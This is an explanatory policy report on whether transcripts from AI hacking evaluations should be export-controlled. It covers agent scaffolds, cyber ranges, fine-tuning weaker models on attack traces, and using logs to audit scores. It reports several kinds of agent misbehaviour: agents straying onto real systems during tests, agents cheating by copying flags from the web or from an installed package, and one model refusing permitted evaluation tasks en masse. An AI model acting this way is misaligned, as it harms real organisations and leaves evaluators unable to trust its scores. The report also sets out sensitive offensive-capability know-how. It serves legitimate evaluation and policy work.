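# Should Trajectories from Offensive AI Agent Evaluations Be Treated as Controlled Dual-Use Technology?

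## What an evaluation trajectory is and what an export control does

Developers and governments test AI agents on hacking tasks to find out how much harm the agents could do. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory (also called a transcript, log or trace), a step-by-step record of the instructions the agent received, the reasoning it wrote, the commands it ran and the results. The trajectory of a successful attempt contains a working attack.

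Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information may leave a country. Items other than weapons are usually controlled because they are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian uses and also military or harmful ones. Trajectories from hacking tests plausibly fit that description, since defenders can study them and attackers might too. Whether a licence is the right instrument also depends on what the trajectories contain and how well a licence requirement can restrict the spread of a text file.

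### How an offensive evaluation runs

A language model by itself only produces text. To test it as an attacker, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model then runs in a sandbox, a computer or network isolated from outside systems. Evaluators write a task prompt that states the goal, and they decide in advance what counts as success so that a program can usually score the attempt.

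The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described one such setup in an analysis of 6,390 transcripts, covering ten attempts by each of nine models at each of 71 tasks. The model first receives a system message with its role and context, then a message with the task. Its reply can contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to run something. The scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model replies again, until the attempt ends. If a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold inserts a stock prompt to continue. AISI's agents had a Python tool, a command shell, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting answers. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right answer, overran its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments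 that models read and write.

All 71 were capture-the-flag tasks, the simplest type of test. Evaluators hide a string of characters, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the agent proves it has exploited the weakness by retrieving the flag. The target is usually a program written to be broken, so the attack has little use elsewhere.

Exploit-development tasks start from flaws in software in real use. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and an exploit is the code or sequence of steps that makes use of it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, as Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and a real attack needs both. ExploitBench tests exploit building by giving the model descriptions of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, a browser engine for running JavaScript. The score is the number of capabilities, out of 16, that the model's exploit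 reaches, and an exploit that can run any code the attacker chooses earns all 16. ExploitGym covers 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and counts only exploits that can run any code, but it switches standard protections off. ExploitBench leaves them on, so a success there is closer to an attack that would work on a machine in use. The runs behind nearly all the ExploitBench scores that Epoch AI used are already public on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site.

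The most elaborate tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must chain many steps across several machines, as an intruder would. AISI built The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* puts that attack at seven steps. An agent that fails to finish a range still gets credit for the steps it completed.

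Some trajectories involve real targets. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave agents internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened that access before resuming. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A trajectory from such a run may contain details of a real organisation's weaknesses, even if the evaluators did not intend it to.

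### One run in five pieces

In an invented example, an evaluator places an agent on a small simulated company network and tells it to gain control of one server. The agent explores the network, works out that the server runs an old program with a flaw, and exploits the flaw after several failed attempts. Its connection to the server keeps dropping, so it writes a small program that resends the exploit when necessary and passes commands to the server. The record of the whole run is one long file with five parts.

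1. The task prompt and scaffold instructions. The evaluators wrote these before the run: the goal, the rules, the list of tools, and perhaps some general advice on how to work through a problem.
2. The model's reasoning. Here the agent weighs one route against another, guesses why an attempt failed and plans the next one. Dead ends take up much of it.
3. The commands and tool outputs. These show what the agent did and how the network responded, including the layout of the network and the versions of the programs on it.
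4. The working exploit. It exists only if the attack succeeded, and it may be a few lines long.
5. The software that the agent wrote to deliver or steer the exploit. Many runs never produce any. It is the piece nearest to what the international rule on intrusion software was drafted to control.

An attack trace is a trajectory, or the part of one, in which the attack succeeded. In the example, the trace would run from when the agent discovers the flaw to when it controls the server. It would include material from every piece except perhaps the first.

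### What agents can now do

Until 2026, agents could manage only beginners' exercises, so their records were of interest mainly to evaluators. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and had become the first to solve Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both were soft targets because they were small networks with no active defenders and a built-in route to compromise.

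AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. It reported the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168.

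Several test conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected services more easily than the designers had intended. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Zero Energy was hardened by the standards of a test range, which may be why the two results look further apart than they are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's design, responded before the difference was settled, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk had changed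 for all organisations.

Whether trajectories should be controlled depends more on how the agents won than on their score. On Zero Energy, the agents were given only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, devised new techniques and "built or repaired their own tools", which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A trajectory from Zero Energy may therefore record methods that were new to the range's designers, whereas one from The Last Ones records an agent finding a route that the designers already knew. The Zero Energy trajectory may also contain pieces 4 and 5 in a form that no human had written. Exploit development has advanced just as fast. In June, Epoch AI still listed ExploitBench among the tests that were not yet saturated, and by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100% on it.

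### What an export control does

An export control begins with a list of items that a government wants to control. An exporter checks whether an item is on the list, and then whether the destination, the recipient or the intended use requires a licence. A state can add items of its own, but most entries come from lists that groups of states agreed decades ago, according to *Revising export control lists* (2018).

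In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Part 734*, an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. An item that is subject to them but not on their control list is designated EAR99 and can go to most destinations without a licence. A listed item may also be exported without one if it qualifies for a licence exception, which allows exports under stated conditions without a case-by-case application.

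An exported item does not have to be a physical object. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines export to include any transmission out of the country, in any manner. The definition also covers the transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS calls this a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released without handing over a document, either when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology or when somebody explains the technology aloud. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* gives the reason that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory.

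Suppose that an evaluation team in California holds a file that counts as controlled technology. If a member emails it to a colleague in Paris, that is an export to France. If she opens it on a shared screen with an Indian colleague in the room, that is a deemed export to India. BIS tells applicants that a deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same material to the colleague's country would require one. The relevant country is that of the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain falls under the rules for Britain. Someone with a US green card falls outside the deemed-export rule. For a laboratory that hires internationally, this rule could matter more day to day than the rules on sending files abroad.

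In export control law, "technology" means only information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Other information is not subject to the regulations, so a dangerous document can be exported without a licence unless a regulator ties it to a listed item or writes a new entry. The regulations also exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, which is research that its authors ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict (some encryption software is an exception). A team might therefore need a licence to send a trajectory to one foreign partner but not to post it publicly.

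The most important shared list for hacking tools comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Its dual-use list covers items related to intrusion software, which is, roughly, software that evades or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or change how a program runs. The lists have no legal force until a state writes them into national law, and each state decides whether and how to do that, as the security company Rapid7 explains in *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Members decide by consensus, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* lists the United States and Russia as members but not China. All 42 governments would have to agree to a new entry for trajectories and then implement it separately, and it would still not bind China, one of the main countries that build capable models. The United States could act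 faster alone, but its rule would cover American records and leave British or French evaluators free to share similar ones.

### Logs, prompts and attack traces

The three objects in dispute correspond to different pieces of the file. People write prompts (piece 1) before any attack and can reuse them with another model. Prompts contain no exploit, but they may still have some value to an attacker, since AISI thought better scaffolding could have improved even the Zero Energy results, as Zorz notes. But controlling prompts would mean controlling advice about how to organise work, much of which would serve an ordinary programming agent equally well.

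Logs in the broad sense are whole trajectories, successful or not, and many contain little of interest. In AISI's sample of 6,390 transcripts, about 30% of those from one model show it repeatedly declining to take part. Even the newest models in the sample, released in 2025, failed every attempt at almost half of the tasks. A licence requirement for trajectories as a class would have covered all of these refusals and failures. The proportion of harmless records is presumably falling, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the hardest range available.

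The case for control is strongest for attack traces, but it varies with the target. A trace from a capture-the-flag task contains an attack on a program that nobody uses. A trace from an exploit-development task may contain an exploit that works on a browser its owner has not updated. A trace from a cyber range may contain only well-known steps in a sensible order, or it may contain a new technique.

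A rule could treat these objects differently if somebody can separate them, but that is harder than the numbered list suggests. AISI found that some models wrote their reasoning into their scripts as comments, which puts piece 2 inside the code. Many of the transcripts were also longer than 10,000 words, and an evaluator with a batch of several thousand transcripts would have to find out what was in them before deciding whether the batch needed a licence.

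## How a released trace could help an attacker

An attacker could use a released trace to repeat the attack it records, or combine it with many other traces to train a model to attack better. Repeating the attack requires the exploit and any software written to deliver it (pieces 4 and 5 of the example file). Training relies more on the reasoning and the commands (pieces 2 and 3), so a trace can be useless for one purpose and valuable for the other. In both cases, releasing the trace adds harm only to the extent that attackers could not have got the same help elsewhere.

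### Repeating a recorded attack

Attackers do most of the work on an exploit before they first use it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) counts reverse engineering, construction and testing as fixed costs, because an attacker does this work once however many victims follow. This gives attackers a reason to target widely used systems, where one exploit can reach more victims. An attacker who obtains a trace with a working exploit skips this work. For that reason, *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of agents on real mobile apps, leaves its run logs out of its public release.

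The attacker does not have to understand the trace, since another agent can read it. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* by giving six models public write-ups, in which human players explain how they solved a capture-the-flag exercise. The average number of exercises solved per model rose from 168 to 217 out of 658, although only 150 of the exercises had a matching write-up.

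A released trace mostly saves time for an agent that could have succeeded without it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research institute RAND, reports that one model exploited the progress another model had left on a target, which saved time and money. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents share a memory of verified facts, failed routes and reusable scripts, roughly what a good trace contains. Without the memory, the system solved 28 of 40 exploit-building tasks, down from 30, and took 76% longer to succeed.

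How much an attacker gains from reusing a trace directly depends on whether the target exists outside the test and whether its owner has fixed the flaw. Most capture-the-flag targets exist only in the test. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and attackers know that many owners are slow to install it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that the telecommunications company Verizon found that attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, and that the security company Mandiant found exploitation to be the most common way in, at 33% of the intrusions whose starting point it could identify. Known flaws and slow patching remain central to these incidents, so a trace of an attack on a patched flaw keeps some value for months or years after the patch comes out. But an attacker can often get an exploit for a known flaw elsewhere. Unskilled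 attackers used to depend on code written by skilled programmers, as Sperisen and colleagues note, and an agent can now write it for them on demand.

Finally, the steps in a trace may not work on other systems. An exploit that corrupts a program's memory usually depends on the program's exact version and settings, so it may need rework to run elsewhere. An attack on a configuration mistake works on every machine with the same mistake, but such attacks are often already public. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) studied one family of them, in which an intruder with an ordinary account on a Linux machine takes full control of it. A community-run index lists the standard Unix programs that can be used to do this. A trace is most useful to an attacker when its method works on many systems and has not yet been written down. The new techniques that AISI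 saw on Zero Energy may meet both conditions.

### Training a weaker model on successful runs

The usual way to train on trajectories is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means discarding the failed runs and training an existing model further on the successful ones. Zhuo and colleagues used this method with CTF-Dojo, their collection of exercises.

1. Collect tasks on which a program can check success. CTF-Dojo packages 658 capture-the-flag exercises from a public teaching archive so that each runs in its own isolated container.
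2. Run a capable model, the teacher, on every task several times and log everything. Each run could last up to 40 turns.
3. Throw away the failures. The teachers produced 1,006 successful runs. The team kept at most two per exercise, so that easy exercises would not dominate, and dropped runs that were too long to train on. That left 486 traces from 274 exercises.
4. Train a weaker model, the student, to predict what the teacher wrote at each step, given everything that came before.

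The fourth step comes down to a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, state theirs in full. For a trace whose tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L = − Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ) / Σ wₜ

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote, and wₜ is a weight. Commands and final answers have weight 1, reasoning has weight 0.8, and the task prompt and the target's responses have weight 0. The student thus learns what to think and do next in a given situation. It does not learn to predict how the target will respond.

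The CTF-Dojo teachers were DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The students were three sizes of another open-weight model, Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their scores, averaged over three sets of exercises, rose by 5.6, 5.6 and 9.9 percentage points. Much of the largest model's gain came on high-school exercises, where its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional exercises, its score rose from 5% to 17.5%, or from about two tasks to seven.

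The same team had already shown in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that an attacker does not need the exercises themselves. They started from 6,188 public write-ups and had DeepSeek-V3-0324 play two roles. One copy played a contestant who had not seen the write-up. The other had the write-up and played the computer, inventing plausible responses and dropping a small hint when the contestant got stuck. Training on the 9,464 simulated traces that the team kept raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's score by 11.4 points, only 1.5 points more than training on CTF-Dojo's 486 traces of real runs. Past a few hundred traces, the number of traces seems to matter less than whether the commands in them actually ran.

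Two projects from 2026 went beyond exercises to flaws in real software. Both measured progress on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the flaw and must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. *CyberDualEval* (2026) distinguishes a proof of concept from an exploit, which has to achieve something an attacker wants, such as running code on the target or reading private data. Some proofs of concept are close to being exploits and others are far from it, so a CyberGym score doesn't measure how often an agent produces a working attack.

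*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) turned public vulnerability records into tasks and collected traces from GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The researchers gave GLM 5.2 a general written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities but no solutions. They then trained the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on the traces to produce OpenAegis. Qwen 3.5 had solved 29.6% of CyberGym with an hour per task, and OpenAegis solved 58.1% without seeing the procedure. It also beat GLM 5.2, which solved 43.3% without the procedure and 46.5% with the procedure but a shorter time limit. OpenAegis appears to have learned a way of working. In the test logs, it compiled programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times, against 155 for the original model, and it submitted five or more guesses far less often.

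Li and colleagues, a team of seven, used a much larger collection of traces, 164,269 in total. Of these, 136,092 come from security and hardware tasks that the team built, largely from public vulnerability records, the history of the Linux kernel and its own stock of exercises. The rest come from ordinary programming. The teacher models included open-weight models and commercial ones whose access restrictions the team had circumvented. The best of the three student models, Feyospace-s1, scored 63.24% on CyberGym, and the team presents this as proof that a small group can train a leading model. However, its base model already scored 54.51%, so the traces account for less than nine percentage points. The other two students started lower and gained far more.

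None of the three students did well at building exploits, and none reached the top two of ExploitBench's five tiers. Li and colleagues then trained a different model on their exploit-building traces alone. Its score rose from 12.96% to 19.05% of the available capabilities, and on two flaws it gained partial control over the browser engine, but it never gained full control. Models seem to learn from traces how to trigger a flaw much more readily than how to turn it into an attack.

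The method has mostly worked in smaller studies too. *CyberForge* (2026) describes 1,034 tasks made by planting flaws in code. In all six pairings of student and teacher models, training raised the student's score on a test called SEC-bench, by between 3.3 and 14.7 points. Models also improved when trained on their own successful runs, so a stronger teacher helps but is not essential. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,000 walkthroughs of simulated intrusions more than doubled the share of tasks it completed on another test, to 72.72%.

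| Source of the traces | Traces | Teacher | Student | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues | 486 | DeepSeek-V3-0324, Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3 32B | Three exercise sets | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues | 9,464 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Qwen3 32B | Three exercise sets | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Normann and colleagues | 2,000 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3 4B | Taking over Linux machines | 40.8% | 79.2% |
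| *CyberForge*, largest gain | 1,194 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemma 4 31B | SEC-bench | 58.0% | 72.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Not stated | GLM 5.2 | Qwen 3.5 397B | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 164,269 | Several, open and commercial | Qwen3.6 35B | CyberGym | 9.75% | 51.29% |
| Same | Same | Same | Qwen3.5 122B | CyberGym | 29.07% | 50.07% |
| Same | Same | Same | Qwen3.8 27B | CyberGym | 54.51% | 63.24% |

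These teams made their own traces, mostly with publicly downloadable models and from public vulnerability records and write-ups, so none of them needed a released evaluation record.

### Why the method failed on gpt-oss

OpenAI tried the same method in 2025 and gained little or nothing from it. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, the company tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This training improved the model's results on 264 capture-the-flag exercises slightly at best.

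They also tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They ran an internal precursor of OpenAI's o3 model on some of the exercises and trained gpt-oss on the successful runs, but its scores did not improve. They suspected that the style of these runs was too different from gpt-oss's own, so they had gpt-oss reword every message and trained it on the result. That did not improve its scores either. None of the extra techniques, including this one, added more than four points.

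Wallace and colleagues think the reason is that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. If earlier training had not fixed these problems, a few more security exercises were unlikely to. The other experiments fit this explanation fairly well. The three Feyospace students gained less the higher they started: 42 points from 10%, 21 points from 29% and 9 points from 55%. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a small programming model that had solved none of the exercises in their three sets, and afterwards it solved 46% of the high-school ones. It presumably learned more from the traces about operating the tools than about hacking. *CyberForge* is harder to explain this way, because its largest gain went to a student that already scored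 58%.

The amount of data is a weaker explanation. Wallace and colleagues list their small, narrow training set as a limitation, but CTF-Dojo's traces came from about as many exercises and raised its best student model's score by almost ten points.

The fit between teacher and student matters more. Li and colleagues found that small students learned from the long, explicit reasoning of mid-level teachers but learned little from the terse reasoning of the strongest ones. Students below roughly 300 billion parameters copied the short form without learning the reasoning behind it. Normann and colleagues tested this by training the same 4-billion-parameter model on six versions of 2,000 traces. The student succeeded in 73.2% of trial runs when trained on the teacher's full reasoning, 58.2% with shortened reasoning, and 56.4% with none. The rate fell from 73.2% to 65.2% when the teacher had been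 shown the solution, apparently because its traces then contained less exploration and less recovery from mistakes.

Style cannot be the whole story for gpt-oss, though, since rewording the traces did not help.

The best training methods also use more than traces. Normann and colleagues followed training on traces with reinforcement learning, which raised their model's score from 79.2% to 93.3%. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports that imitation improved a model's written attack plans only marginally and that reinforcement learning did clearly better. *CT0* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an agent has to act in situations created by its own choices, few of which appear in a file of someone else's runs. In that project, a larger open model guides the student model token by token through the student's own attempts. For these methods, practice targets and a model to learn from matter more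 to an attacker than a file of finished runs. Traces still help at the start, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already succeeds some of the time.

The gpt-oss result is good evidence that traces do little for a student model that is already a capable agent and only somewhat weaker than its teacher. It is much weaker evidence about students that are far weaker than their teachers. In 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues tried, including o3, failed on all five of their simulated networks unless it received hints. Their teacher therefore could not have supplied a trace of a long intrusion, but a 2026 model can.

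### What it would cost to make the trace again

If an attacker can produce an equivalent trace with a model that is already available, the released trace saves the attacker at most the cost of producing one. That cost is c/p dollars on average, where c is the cost of one attempt in dollars and p is the probability that it succeeds.

This figure is now tiny for exercises. Sperisen and colleagues used the capture-the-flag exercises from an earlier RAND study, in which people almost never solved the harder ones, even with help from 2025 chatbots. In April 2026, publicly available Claude models solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no knowledge of security.

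Building exploits for real flaws costs more but is still cheap. Wang and colleagues ran their system with two open-weight models on ExploitGym, where the agent starts from an input that triggers the flaw. With GLM-5.2, each attempt cost $4.80 and 79 of 225 succeeded, or about $14 per exploit. With GLM-5.3, on a larger selection of tasks, each attempt cost $20.91 and 157 of 485 succeeded, or about $65 per exploit. The team's own, more cautious estimates are $53 and $116, because they count every untried task as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more tasks overall but cost about $147 per attempt and $436 per exploit. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports an average of $0.97 and eight minutes per vulnerability, failures included, for flaws in Java and JavaScript code.

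These prices somewhat understate what an attacker would pay, because the experts on Wang's team selected the tasks and ExploitGym switches off standard protections that an attacker would have to defeat. But an ordinary criminal could afford even ten times the price, and because GLM is open-weight, no provider could refuse the request or notice it.

Training traces can be even cheaper. The teacher model that Normann and colleagues used cost about half a cent per successful run on their test. At that rate, 2,000 traces would cost about $10, compared with $121 for the computing time to train the student model. Attackers who want traces for this kind of attack can therefore generate their own instead of waiting for a release.

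New models also make old traces less useful for training. In 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on CTF-Dojo's traces solved about seven of Cybench's 40 tasks. In late 2026, Wang and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, without extra training, solved 33 of them with a basic scaffold and 39 with theirs. New models also make the Feyospace student models less useful, since Li and colleagues measured 80.6% on CyberGym for GLM-5.3 and 82.9% for Kimi K3, both of which anyone can download. Training on traces still gives an attacker a small model that does a narrow job well on cheap hardware. The model Normann's team trained runs on a single consumer graphics card.

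The regeneration argument has limits. An average price doesn't show which tasks an available model never solves. GLM-5.2 failed 146 of its 225 attempts, and for some of those tasks the success rate p may be zero, in which case an attacker could not generate the trace at any price until a better model came out. The prices also assume that the attacker knows where the flaw is, whereas a trace that reveals an unknown flaw saves the attacker the whole search. Finally, attackers cannot always get the same access to a commercial model. The median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange.

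More fundamentally, the argument puts a limit on how much each attacker saves, but not on how much damage follows. An exploit that costs $40,000 to develop can do millions of dollars of harm. The release changed little if the attacker would have spent the $40,000 anyway, but it made the attack possible if the attacker could not have afforded it.

### A hypothetical example

The following three cases and their prices are hypothetical, but the prices are in line with measured ones where measurements exist. Suppose all three records become public on the same day.

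The first is a trace of an exercise built on a flaw that the vendor patched years ago. An open-weight agent can attempt the same exercise for $5 and succeeds half the time, so a new successful trace costs $10 on average. The released trace is therefore worth at most $10 to anyone, and nothing to someone who has found a free write-up.

The second trace contains a working exploit for a flaw in a popular remote-access product that the vendor does not know about. An attacker without the trace would not know where to look. Suppose an available agent costs $100 per run and one run in 400 finds and exploits a flaw this good. The search would then cost an expected $40,000 and take several weeks. If 20 groups download the trace, they save up to $800,000 in total and can all attack the same day, including some that could never have paid for the search. When the vendor publishes a fix, attackers can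 use it to locate the flaw, and the cost of a new exploit falls to perhaps $100. Once most users have installed the fix, the trace is worth about as much to an attacker as the exercise. The added risk is severe, but it lasts for weeks or months.

The third is a set of 100,000 successful traces from an unreleased model that is well ahead of every open one. Suppose that open models could have produced 80,000 of them at $50 each. Releasing those would save an attacker less than the full $4 million, because nobody would have spent that much when a few hundred or a few thousand traces were enough for several of the gains in the table. The other 20,000 record successes on tasks that open models always fail, so nobody outside the developer can produce those until open models catch up. If that takes eight months, the set gives an attacker at most an eight-month head start, and only if training on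 it works.

The main uncertainty about bulk releases is whether training on them would work. The gpt-oss result and small students' trouble with terse reasoning are reasons to doubt it. A large student might do better but would be expensive to train. Yang and colleagues used 256 data-centre processors. States and companies are therefore more likely to benefit than lone criminals. A student would also learn mainly the kinds of attack in the training set. The model that Normann and colleagues trained took over the machine in every run of the ten scenarios whose type it had practised, but in only two of ten runs on a type they had deliberately left out.

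### The traces that add risk

A trace adds real risk if it contains a working exploit for a software flaw that most users have not yet patched, especially if the flaw is not publicly known. One such trace is enough to do harm, whichever model produced it. Traces from runs that strayed onto real systems also add risk, because no public patch will fix a particular organisation's weaknesses. So do traces that record a widely usable technique that nobody has published.

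A large set of traces from a model well ahead of open models may also add risk, even if every target was synthetic. The risk is greater if the traces include the model's full reasoning and cover attacks that available models cannot carry out. There is less evidence for this, because no experiment tested a teacher model that far ahead.

Most other trajectories would help an attacker very little. The bulk of what evaluators have produced so far is failed runs, solved exercises and attacks that an open-weight model can repeat for a few dollars, all of which attackers could generate themselves. A dangerous trace can also become harmless once users install a patch or a new open-weight model can repeat the attack. Reviewers therefore need to know how widely the flaw has been patched and what open-weight models can do on the day of release, as well as what the file contains.

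## What open traces give defenders and evaluators

A published score reports how many tasks an agent solved, but not how. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can mislead. The score may misstate the agent's skill because the agent found a shortcut or the test was broken. It may measure skill correctly but predict little about work outside the test. It may also hide something dangerous that the agent did on the way to a correct answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of publicly available logs and checked their findings against reports from safety evaluators. Some scores were too high because agents had looked up answers online, while a scoring bug in one test suite had understated a Claude model's results by 16%.

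Readers can use the traces to correct such errors, investigate agents that misbehaved, and build defences. Restricting the traces would hinder some of these uses less than others, because some need only a few trusted readers.

### Checking that a success was earned

A capture-the-flag exercise accepts the right flag wherever the agent got it. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) credits the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with documenting the first cheating on Cybench, in late 2025, when agents searched the web for flags and walkthroughs. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate on one set of exercises rose from 12.59% to 24.07% when it gained web access. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a public write-up in the other 8. One agent installed a public Python package that contained every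 flag in the set.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues offered a systematic way to tell earned flags from the rest. They ran six models on 240 exercises from four public collections, for 1,435 attempts in all. Their four-step method traces each flag's provenance, meaning where it came from and what the agent had done before it appeared.

1. Put every command and every response in time order, including those of any helper agents.
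2. Label each step with a phase of an intrusion, such as gathering information or exploitation, and with the technique the agent used.
3. Find three events: the first step that genuinely exploits the target, the first appearance of the flag, and the first submission. A program can read the last two directly from the trace. A language model has to judge the first, because the team had no reference solutions.
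4. Compare the order of events. If the target revealed the flag after an exploit, the attempt is a genuine solve. If the flag came from the target with no exploit before it, the attempt is an undemonstrated exploit. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. When a flag appears only in the model's reasoning, a human expert decides whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

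Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every attempt separately. Security researchers then re-judged 92 attempts without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of genuine solves and 86.7% of the verdicts of undemonstrated exploits. The method may therefore deny credit slightly too often, although the gap could be due to chance in a sample this small.

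The attempts yielded 1,056 flags. An executed attack supported 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, the trace showed no attack, but experts confirmed that the agent had derived the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2%, or 171 flags, had neither form of support, yet ordinary scoring would have counted them all as successes. Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 points and changed the models' ranking. In 151 of the unsupported cases, the exercise had left the flag exposed. Cheating, through memory or outside lookup, explained only 17.

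Milner and colleagues also tested whether the check would work with less than the full trace. A detector that looked only at the command that first produced the flag raised an alarm on 29.0% of the unsupported flags, but also on 28.2% of the supported ones. Summary statistics about each run did little better than chance. Publishing a summary beside each score would therefore not let outsiders repeat this check. A redacted trace might, if it kept the order of actions and responses.

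The team generated its own traces for this study, so it did not need anyone to release theirs. With a limit of $3 per attempt, the model fees came to at most about $4,300. Because an old exercise trace is cheap to regenerate, it is nearly worthless to an attacker, and researchers lose little if an evaluator withholds it. Outsiders cannot regenerate a run that used an unreleased model, a private range or disabled safeguards, so they can check those results only if the evaluator shares the trace.

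### Finding faults in the test

AISI's 6,390 transcripts came from models released between February 2024 and May 2025. The pass rates looked unremarkable, with newer models solving more tasks. To understand these results, AISI read a sample of failed attempts, then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts. It then searched a subset for revealing phrases and had another model label the messages.

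In the transcripts of the model that refused about 30% of the time, each refused attempt ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were variants of an apology and a refusal. The model usually entered its refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program recorded the refused attempts as failures. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused. In a safety test, underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it, because an attacker who got past the refusals could use the model's full ability.

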